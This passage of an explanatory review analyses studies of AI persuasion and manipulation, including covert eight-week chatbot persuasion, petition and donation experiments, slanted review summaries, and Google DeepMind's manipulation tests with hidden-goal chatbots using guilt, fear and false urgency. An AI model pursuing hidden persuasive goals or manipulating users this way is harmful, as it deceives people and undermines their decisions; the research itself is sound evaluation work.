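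Exclusions in the first session of Chan and colleagues' experiment could matter more. The researchers removed 39 people who failed attention checks and recruited replacements. If a long conversation with a chatbot made people more likely to fail the checks, the groups would no longer be fully comparable.

The same worst-case calculation is almost uninformative for the 2026 study of political persuasion, in which 2,782 of the original 4,055 participants (about 69%) returned. If the missing participants in one group all held opinions at one end of a 100-point scale and those in the other group all held opinions at the other end, the estimate could move by about 30 points in either direction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore relied on milder assumptions. They found that return rates did not differ between people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans, and that AI's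 advantage remained after several corrections for dropout. These checks support the 1.5-point advantage over humans more directly than the 1.9-point effect compared with the control group. The researchers also registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up.

In the moral judgment study, the six people who dropped out did not differ significantly from the others in age, gender or first ratings. With only six people, such tests could detect only very large differences. They also compare traits measured before the conversation, but the bias from dropout depends on how much the chatbot had changed people's judgments.

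People who return may remember their earlier answers. Someone who rated an act 7 after talking to a chatbot may repeat the 7 two weeks later to be consistent, which would make the effect look more durable than it is. This is less likely after ten months. In the robbery experiment, repeating the test may instead have planted false details in the control group. Researchers can measure both problems by giving a random half of each group only the later test, but they then need more participants.

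### One conversation or eight weeks of them

All these experiments measured what was left of one conversation or a few. People who use a chatbot every day may hear the same misleading claim repeatedly, and small effects could accumulate. Suppose people hear a claim once a week, each exposure moves their belief by *e* points, and they keep a share *r* of any change from one week to the next. Immediately after the *n*th exposure:

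total shift = *e* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹)

If each exposure moves belief by 1 point, the total after eight weeks depends heavily on how much people retain:

| Share kept each week | Eight weekly exposures of 1 point | One 10-point conversation in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 10.0 |

If people retain 80% of the effect each week, repeated small exposures end up with twice the effect of a single conversation that was ten times as persuasive. A study of a single conversation measures the initial effect, *e*, and can estimate the weekly retention rate, *r*, with a follow-up. It can't show whether later exposures work as well as the first. People may tire of an argument, or each repetition may make it more convincing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

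It is also uncertain whether people would be exposed to a persuasive message outside an experiment, where they can avoid the subject or close the chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation mostly measure acceptance, because they make sure that people receive the message.

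Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated exposure to AI persuasion in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

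| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The 21 points are not comparable with the 12.9 points in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. On a yes-or-no question, a point means that one more person in 100 chose the AI's side. On an agreement scale, a point means that the average answer moved by one hundredth of the scale, which can happen without anyone changing sides. Even within this experiment, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one when measured in standard deviations but about a twentieth when measured in points, though rounding accounts for some of that difference.

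The covert effect may have been small because the policy rarely came up, the arguments were too subtle to work, or their influence faded before the final measurement. Fading alone could account for much of the gap if the researchers measured the open conversation's effect soon afterward. If only 14% of that effect remained, as in the 2026 follow-up, 0.36 standard deviations would fall to about 0.05, close to the covert result. The two figures therefore don't show that covert persuasion is one-twentieth as dangerous in the long run.

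The covert result is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it. With that margin, the true effect could be as large as about 0.12, which is still only a third of the open conversation's effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. A calculation shows how much this could matter. If an open conversation moves 21 people in 100, but only 5% of the public would ever choose to have one, then:

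effect on the public = 0.05 × 21 = about 1 point

The 5% is invented, but any realistic estimate of harm needs a figure like it. An effect of 1 point could still decide a close election if the same chatbot pushed enough voters in one direction. In the experiment, however, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so its effects on people with opposite views would partly cancel out in a vote.

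The argument about exposure applies less well to misleading answers that people sought out. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may act on the answer the same day, so a false answer could do serious harm even if the person forgot it within a week. For beliefs that guide repeated choices, such as how much of a medicine to take, harm depends on how long the belief lasts and how often the chatbot repeats it. We can't estimate either one from an eight-week experiment with a slanted political chatbot.

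## Opinions versus actions in petitions and donations

Velez and colleagues measured what people thought about a policy, but campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, give money or sign a petition. Most studies of AI persuasion measure only opinions, which leaves readers to assume that actions follow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both.

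### Real petitions and real money

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions run by British campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the group behind it on seven-point scales, then talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants, the control group, instead chatted with an AI about recycling, fluoride, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then rated their support again.

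The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website, agreed to receive emails from the campaign group, and clicked a button. Participants could say "yes" and still give up at any point before finishing.

In Study 1, people could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the group, and raise 3p for it each time they clicked on the screen, up to 100 times. They could then switch the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In Study 2, they chose whether 25p should go to the group, to GiveWell or to neither.

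| Effect of the persuasive conversation | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Chose the campaign group over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 | – |

AI influenced all of these actions, but by very different amounts, so even one real action can be a poor guide to another. Petition signing rose far more than donations from people's own bonuses, which went up by an average of only 8p. The extra clicks were worth about 7p, and the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

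The experiments tested persuasion in general, not misleading output. The researchers did not tell the models to make false claims, and someone who signed a petition to protect trees may have understood what they were signing. The models did hide their purpose, which could have misled people about why the subject had come up, although the researchers explained the study afterward. To count the extra signatures as harm, we would need evidence that people signed because of a false belief or unwarranted confidence.

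### Different strategies changed opinions and actions

Study 1 combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction: give facts about the petition's subject, give facts about the campaign group, or follow one of 200 randomly chosen persuasion prompts. Across these 15 combinations, the effect on people's support for the petition was almost unrelated to the effect on whether they signed it (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

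Study 2 compared eight strategies. The AI could appeal to emotion, help people plan when and how to act, describe them as people who act on their values, or lead them from small commitments to larger ones. It could also ask them to imagine regretting inaction, give facts about the issue, or explain what individual actions achieve. In the eighth, the AI chose freely among the others. Effects on support and effects on signing were again only weakly correlated (r = 0.18).

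Compared with other strategies, facts about the issue worked better for changing opinions than for getting signatures. In Study 1, facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively). In Study 2, facts were among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Information still led people to act, increasing signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy.

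In conditions where people reported learning more, their opinions changed more (r = 0.87 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 2), but they were no more likely to sign a petition (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

A safeguard could therefore look effective when measured by opinions but not when measured by actions. Suppose a developer stopped a chatbot from using the fact-heavy strategy, and it used something like the random prompts instead. Based on the Study 1 figures, its effect on opinions would fall by about two-thirds, but its effect on petition signing would stay the same.

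One possible reason for the split is that the AI changed the opinions of some people and the actions of others. It shifted opinions mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who had. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues relate this to the political science distinction between persuading people and mobilizing them. The analysis was exploratory, but a further check suggested that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale.

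Misleading output can do harm that a measure of belief shift would not detect. Someone who already thinks a vaccine is dangerous may still plan to have it, and a chatbot could persuade that person to cancel the appointment without changing the belief.

### Why the missing correlation is weak evidence

Fifteen conditions and eight strategies are too few points to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in Study 1 and from −0.60 to 0.79 in Study 2. The results are compatible with either a fairly strong positive relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures or a negative one.

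The effects are also uncertain. Each combination in Study 1 had only about 430 participants, so its signing rate could have a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. In Study 2, the eight effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points. The test statistic for differences between the strategies was 22.4, and it would have averaged 7 if they had all worked equally well. Roughly a third of the variation between strategies could therefore be chance. A correlation is hard to detect when the effects on signing vary so little.

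The strategies' effects on support varied widely, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but the differences in signatures were small. If every strategy gets a similar number of signatures, a campaign can't learn much from a study of opinions about which one to choose.

Signing a petition also takes only a minute and risks little more than some unwanted emails, so people may do it without much conviction. Opinions could matter more for decisions with higher stakes, such as the financial and health choices in Google DeepMind's manipulation tests. The researchers also paid participants to talk to the AI, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people's attention outside a paid study may be harder than choosing the right argument.

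### Opinion as a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers have long had to decide when one outcome can stand in for another. To find out whether a drug prevents disability without waiting years, they may measure something that changes sooner. This is called a surrogate endpoint, a kind of proxy outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, examines whether relapses in the first year can stand in for worsening disability at two years.

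In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe as the pioneering step in the field. A test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. For this to work, the surrogate has to predict the real outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. If opinion is the surrogate and signing is the real outcome, the second requirement is:

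P(person signs | opinion, type of conversation) = P(person signs | opinion)

Once we know someone's opinion after the conversation, knowing whether the conversation was persuasive or neutral should not help us predict whether they will sign the petition. Two people who support the petition equally should be equally likely to sign, even if an AI urged only one of them to do so.

Measuring opinion appears to be a poor substitute for measuring action. In Study 2, some strategies did not significantly change support for the petition, but all eight significantly increased signing. A safety evaluator who measured only support could have cleared a strategy that raised signing by at least 16 points.

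The averages point the same way. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points. If signing rises with support in a straight line, a difference of one standard deviation in support can therefore go with a difference of at most 50 points in signing. The conversations in Study 2 raised support by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, so:

largest effect on signing through support = 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points

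The actual effect was 19.7 points, which leaves at least 12 points to explain in some other way. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters. The relationship may be nonlinear, but this pattern makes it less likely that a small change in opinion led many people who were already close to signing to sign.

Few proxies would pass Prentice's test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning medical trials, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. A proxy that captures only part of an effect can still be useful if it predicts the rest.

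Weir and Taylor describe two levels at which researchers assess a surrogate. At the individual level, they ask whether people who score higher on the surrogate also do better on the real outcome. At the trial level, they ask whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the real outcome. The correlations in the petition experiments resemble the trial-level test, except that they compare strategies instead of trials. They don't show whether a person's opinion affects their decision to sign.

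An invented example shows how effects on opinions and actions can differ. A petition campaign contacts three groups of 100 people. The first group hears nothing persuasive, the second hears facts that win over ten people, and the third gets help planning when to sign.

| | Supporters | Supporters who sign | Others who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 50 | 40% | 10% | 25 |
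| Facts | 60 | 40% | 10% | 28 |
| Planning | 50 | 70% | 10% | 40 |

In every group, supporters are at least four times as likely to sign as other people, so opinion matters to each person's decision. The facts produce three extra signatures by changing opinions, but planning produces 15 without changing any. A campaign that ranked the two methods by their effect on opinion would therefore choose the one that produces fewer signatures.

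Changes in opinion can also overstate changes in action. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief in them but had little effect on the posts people wrote. Because the error can go in either direction, a fixed adjustment can't correct it.

### AI against professional fundraisers

The paper on political persuasion by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026, tracked people's opinions for up to ten months and also included an experiment on donations. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus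 to the charity. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with control group | +21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers with control group | +6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI with canvassers | +14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The paper's summary says that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7p, because the canvassers' effect is uncertain. If their true effect were 1.5p and the difference stayed the same, AI would be about 11 times as effective. If their effect were 11.6p, AI would be just over twice as effective.

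The size of AI's advantage over canvassers also depends on whether researchers count donors or money. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI, and those who gave donated about 13p more on average, so counting only donors would miss much of the difference.

The researchers did not try to mislead anyone in this experiment either. They instructed the AI to use facts, and giving to Save the Children is not in itself a harm, though it could be if people gave because of false claims about what a donation achieves. In the paper's experiments on policy opinions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If that is also true of donations, a fundraiser could raise as much money with false claims as with accurate ones.

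About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. By contrast, AI's small remaining effect on political opinions was still detectable after five to ten months.

The donation follow-up was too imprecise to show whether AI's influence on actions fades faster than its influence on opinions. AI's remaining advantage over the canvassers was 1.4p, with a confidence interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. In the opinion experiments, AI kept about 27% of its advantage over human persuaders. Keeping the same share of its original 14.7p advantage in donations would leave 4.0p. The interval includes both 4.0p and zero, so the advantage could have faded at a similar rate or disappeared completely.

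A repeated donation, made from a new bonus, measures whether the conversation still influences new decisions. It doesn't measure the lasting effect of the first donation, because the charity keeps that money even if the donor never gives again. Similarly, a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest.

### Summaries that turned criticism into praise

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) ran a shopping experiment on misleading content. They asked language models to summarize Amazon reviews of electronics and looked for summaries that changed the tone of the original. They then tested how such changes affected 70 people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose extreme examples, such as a positive summary of a negative review.

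People who read these summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The paper calls them "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%.

The summaries were misleading because they gave a false impression of what the reviewer thought. They may not have misled people about the product, since the reviewer might have been unfair. To find out, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of the product's quality.

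Nobody in the experiment spent any money, so the answers are stated intentions, a proxy for real purchases. The effect was much smaller on a second measure. In a reply to a reviewer, Alessa and colleagues report that the misleading summaries raised the price people said they would pay by 4.5%.

The two results could both be right. Suppose a radio costs $50 and someone who reads the original review would pay up to $48.50. If the summary raises that limit by 4.5%, to about $50.70, the person buys the radio. Their decision has changed, but they have lost only $1.50 by their earlier valuation. However, for this to explain the whole effect, nearly a third of the decisions would have to come from people whose limit was within about 4% of the price. Some participants may instead have said they would buy a product because the summary made it sound good.

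The experiment also doesn't show that AI summaries in general make people buy more, although UC San Diego reports the finding that way. The researchers tested only summaries that had become too positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the direction of every change in tone across 1,000 reviews. The table totals the changes in each direction.

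| Model | Summary more positive than review | Summary more negative than review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

For three of these older models, changes in the two directions were about equally common. Phi-3 Mini made reviews more negative over twice as often as it made them more positive, mostly by turning praise into neutral summaries. Only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, the kind of change that the shopping experiment tested. If each of those raised intended purchases by 32 points, then:

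average effect across all summaries = 0.04 × 32 = about 1.3 points

Overly negative summaries would lower this figure and could push it below zero. A shop that looked only at total sales might therefore see no effect, even though some customers bought products they would otherwise have rejected and others missed products they would have liked.

Some of the measured changes in tone may not be real. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o mini, to label each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched the star ratings for 92% of the 500 reviews they checked. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, it would wrongly report a change for up to 15% of faithful summaries (1 − 0.92²), which is about the rate it reported for three of the four models. The false alarm rate should be lower, because a summary of an ambiguous review is likely to be ambiguous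 too, so the errors are probably not independent. Human readers would need to check a sample of the summaries to establish how often shoppers see a misleading one.

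## Google DeepMind's manipulation tests and the legal meaning of harm

A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to choose whether to measure its influence by people's opinions, promises or spending. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recorded all three in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, made by their employer, Google DeepMind, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The conversations covered public policy, finance and health. The effects ranged from very large to slightly negative.

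The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exaggerating a danger or misrepresenting facts. Much manipulation therefore misleads people, but a chatbot can also manipulate someone without giving them a false belief, such as by making them feel guilty about not signing a petition.

### Four outcomes compared with cards

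Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their support for a policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or show which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The control group turned over cards that favored one side. The second group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation (the goal-only chatbot). The third group talked to a chatbot instructed to pursue its hidden goal with particular manipulative techniques (the instructed chatbot). Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and made two choices.

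| Outcome | What counted |
|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | The person started on the persuader's side, or at 50, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale |
| Belief flipped | The person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint |
| Commitment in principle | The person agreed to sign a petition, or asked to consult a financial or health adviser |
| Money committed | The person gave up part of a bonus to donate to a non-profit group, to invest, or to try a supplement |

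The groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

The two belief measures exclude some large changes and count some tiny ones. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, while someone who moves from 5 to 49 counts as unaffected.

The next table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Each cell gives the figures for the cards, the goal-only chatbot and the instructed chatbot, in that order.

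| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Belief flipped | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Commitment in principle | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Money committed | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios:

odds = number of people with the outcome ÷ number without it

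odds ratio = odds with the chatbot ÷ odds with the cards

In finance, the instructed chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 316 of 644 people (49%), compared with 99 of 588 (17%) with the cards. The chatbot's share was 2.9 times as high. The odds ratio is larger, at 4.76, because it compares odds, which divide the number of people whose beliefs were strengthened by the number whose beliefs were not. The odds were 0.96 (316/328) with the chatbot and 0.20 (99/489) with the cards.

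Odds ratios can also make similar effects look different. In finance, the instructed chatbot flipped the beliefs of an extra 30 people in every 100 and strengthened those of an extra 32, but its odds ratio for flipped beliefs was only 3.44.

### Twelve answers to one question

The table below gives the odds ratios for the goal-only chatbot and then the instructed one, and shows which differences from the cards were statistically significant.

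| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.39, 1.46 (both significant) | 3.53, 4.76 (both significant) | 0.73 (significantly lower), 1.04 (not significant) |
| Belief flipped | 1.83, 2.10 (both significant) | 3.05, 3.44 (both significant) | 0.79 (not significant), 1.42 (significant) |
| Commitment in principle | 1.25, 1.34 (both significant) | 1.16, 1.20 (neither significant) | 1.05, 1.07 (neither significant) |
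| Money committed | 1.25, 1.25 (neither significant) | 1.38, 1.52 (both significant) | 1.02, 1.16 (neither significant) |

Depending on which result it chose, a developer could truthfully report that its model raises the odds of a stronger financial belief nearly fivefold, that it has no detectable effect on what people spend on their health, or even that the goal-only chatbot strengthened fewer health beliefs than a set of cards did.

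Summarizing the table by counting significant results can also be misleading. For the goal-only chatbot in policy, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both petitions and donations. Only the effect on petitions was significant, because fewer people donated and the estimate was less precise. The 95% confidence interval for donations ran from 0.98 to 1.58, so the chatbot may well have increased them. The policy results therefore don't show that it affected petitions but had no effect on donations.

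The ranking of the three subjects depends on whether the chatbot is compared with the cards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. By odds ratio, which compares the instructed chatbot with the cards, the chatbot was best at strengthening beliefs about finance, followed by policy and then health. The order is reversed for the share of people whose beliefs grew stronger after talking to it, which was 59% for health, 56% for policy and 49% for finance.

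Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that health may come last by odds ratio partly because the health cards were themselves persuasive. They presented the arguments as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards gave the views of analysts. A control group that saw no arguments would have shown how much the cards and the chatbots each changed people's minds.

The chatbot also seems to have been worse at discussing health. People who talked to the goal-only version rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.1 on finance and 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive on health. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the low health result reflects Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards, and a model without them might do much better.

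The petition measure also needs careful interpretation because participants received a petition that matched their own final opinion, but the researchers counted only signatures on petitions that matched the chatbot's goal. The chatbot could therefore raise the count by changing people's opinions, without making anyone more willing to sign petitions. In the British petition experiments, everyone assigned to a petition had the chance to sign the same one, and effects on opinion and action were barely correlated across strategies.

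### Differences between countries

Participants in the three countries behaved differently on every outcome in every subject. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others on policy and health, but were more willing to make commitments and spend money. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other countries, 22 were statistically significant. British and American participants were more alike, differing significantly in 5 of the 12 comparisons in the published table (the paper's text mentions 14). Three of those five concerned money, so a company that tested only British people could misjudge how readily Americans would spend.

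Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on manipulation from one country may not apply in another. That is a sensible precaution, but these comparisons don't test it, because they combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read the cards. Indian participants were more willing to commit money, but the comparisons don't show that the AI had more influence on them.

Suppose 40% of people in one country donate after reading cards and 42% donate after talking to a chatbot, while in another country the figures are 10% and 20%. A far larger share of people donate in the first country, but the chatbot's effect is 2 percentage points there and 10 in the second. To find out whether AI manipulates people more in India, the researchers would need to compare this effect across countries.

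### Process harm and outcome harm

The study separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that attempted manipulation does to someone's freedom to think a decision through, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

To estimate process harm, the researchers counted how many of the chatbot's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues:

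- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against another group
- doubt about other people and institutions
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the instructed chatbot's replies contained a cue, compared with 8.8% of the goal-only chatbot's.

These rates depend on whether the researchers count replies or conversations. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues fell independently across five replies, 37% of conversations with the goal-only chatbot would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵), as would 84% of those with the instructed one. Cues probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but a per-reply rate of 9% would still make the goal-only chatbot sound much safer than its per-conversation rate would.

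The rates also depend on whether the user is a person or an AI. When the researchers replaced participants with an AI playing the user, cues appeared in 64.5% of the instructed chatbot's replies and 22.3% of the goal-only chatbot's. A version that only had to help the simulated user decide produced them in 1.9% of replies. The 1.9% figure is the closest to ordinary use, where nobody has given the model a hidden goal.

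Another AI model did the counting, acting as a judge. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample, the experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below zero. The gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is probably too large for such errors to explain, but both rates are approximate.

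### Why more cues did not reliably mean more influence

The instructed chatbot used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the one given only a goal, but the two did not differ detectably on any of the four policy outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success.

The chatbot instructed to manipulate did at least slightly better than the one given only a goal on all 12 outcomes across the three subjects. Three of these differences were statistically significant: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. The researchers counted cues only in policy, so we don't know how much more often the instructed chatbot used them on the other subjects. The results suggest that telling a chatbot to manipulate gives it a modest advantage that is often too small to detect.

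The goal-only chatbot's success is the stronger reason to doubt cue counts as a measure of harm. More than 90% of its policy replies contained none of the eight cues, yet it flipped 46% of opposing opinions, compared with 31% for the cards. It may have changed some of these opinions legitimately, with facts and arguments. But it argued for only one side, and a chatbot that leaves out inconvenient facts can mislead people without using any of the cues.

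People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned another group or cast doubt on people and institutions. These correlations are weak evidence about which of these cues work, because the researchers did not randomly assign the cues or correct for the number of tests. For example, the chatbot may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make the appeal look counterproductive even if it helped.

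The outcome measures are weak in a different way, because they count any change toward what the chatbot promoted, whether or not it harmed the person. In finance, the researchers told the chatbot to promote either the safe fund or the risky one, and someone who moved savings into the safe fund may have been better off. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to good arguments as well as manipulative ones. It measures influence as a proxy for outcome harm.

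### How the results affected releases

Google DeepMind's rules for releasing models rely mainly on outcomes. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of thresholds for dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model crosses the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

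Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the manipulation test for the release of Gemini 3 Pro that November. In the test, 610 people in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot or read cards, and could then donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. The two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and behavior, and the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

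The new model would have counted as worse than its predecessor under a rule based on process harm. Google DeepMind promised to keep monitoring the increase in cues and to explore further safeguards, but it did not treat the increase as an obstacle to release.

The finding of no difference in influence is also weak because the sample was small. Only 421 of the 610 people were in the chatbot condition, and each belief measure applies only to those who started on a particular side, perhaps half of them. If each model had 421 users, the comparison between models would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for an outcome seen in half of people. If the two models shared the 421, the margin would be about 14 points. A new model that changed the minds of 8 more people in every 100 than the old one could easily have appeared no more persuasive.

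By February 2026, Google DeepMind had reduced its published result to one number. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and states that this was below the alert threshold. The text doesn't give the threshold, the subject of the conversations or any result for behavior, although the definition of the capability includes both beliefs and behavior. A month later, Akbulut and colleagues published an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, in finance. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests, but a maximum is hard to interpret unless readers know which outcomes and subjects it covers.

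Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. Even so, the test result can affect whether a model is released, because the company deems a model acceptable to release if it reaches none of the framework's thresholds. The company still tests routinely for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses it separately.

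### Which kind of harm should decide

The argument for basing the limit on outcomes is that a failed attempt at manipulation can't lead to the large-scale harm the framework is meant to prevent. Under a limit on cues, a model would fail if it used scare tactics that made people ignore it, but pass if it changed their minds with selective facts. Developers could also meet such a limit by training a model to avoid the eight listed cues without reducing its influence.

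But experiments can measure outcomes only when little is at stake. Researchers can't ethically talk people into ruinous investments, so they record what happens to a bonus of a few dollars and have to guess how the effect would carry over to someone's savings. King warns that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior elsewhere. Researchers can count manipulation attempts without human participants, because an AI can play the user, so they can test topics that no ethics committee would approve for experiments on people.

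Even measures of attempts can give different results. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the same model agreed to nearly every request. The tests used different prompts and criteria, and a polite argument for an extreme position might count as an attempt to persuade but not as overtly harmful.

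Outcomes are the better guide to how much damage a malicious user could do with a model, because such a user will supply the instructions and care only about results. For everyone else, the important measure is how often the model manipulates people without being asked. Testing the model's influence under hostile instructions can't measure this, so a developer that finds a rise in unprompted manipulative cues should at least delay the release until it has explained the rise.

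### What European law prohibits

Laws also differ in how they combine process and outcome. Akbulut and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright, in fact requires both. The ban on manipulation has four parts, and the experiments provide evidence on only two of them:

| Requirement in Article 5 | Closest measure in the experiments |
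|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Share of replies with manipulative cues |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, or aims to | None |
| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Difference between the chatbot and card groups in petitions and spending |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | None |

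The ban would not cover a chatbot that manipulated millions of people without causing significant harm, or one that led people into terrible decisions through an error rather than manipulation. The Act's explanatory recitals give serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as examples of significant harm, and state that the company need not have intended the harm.

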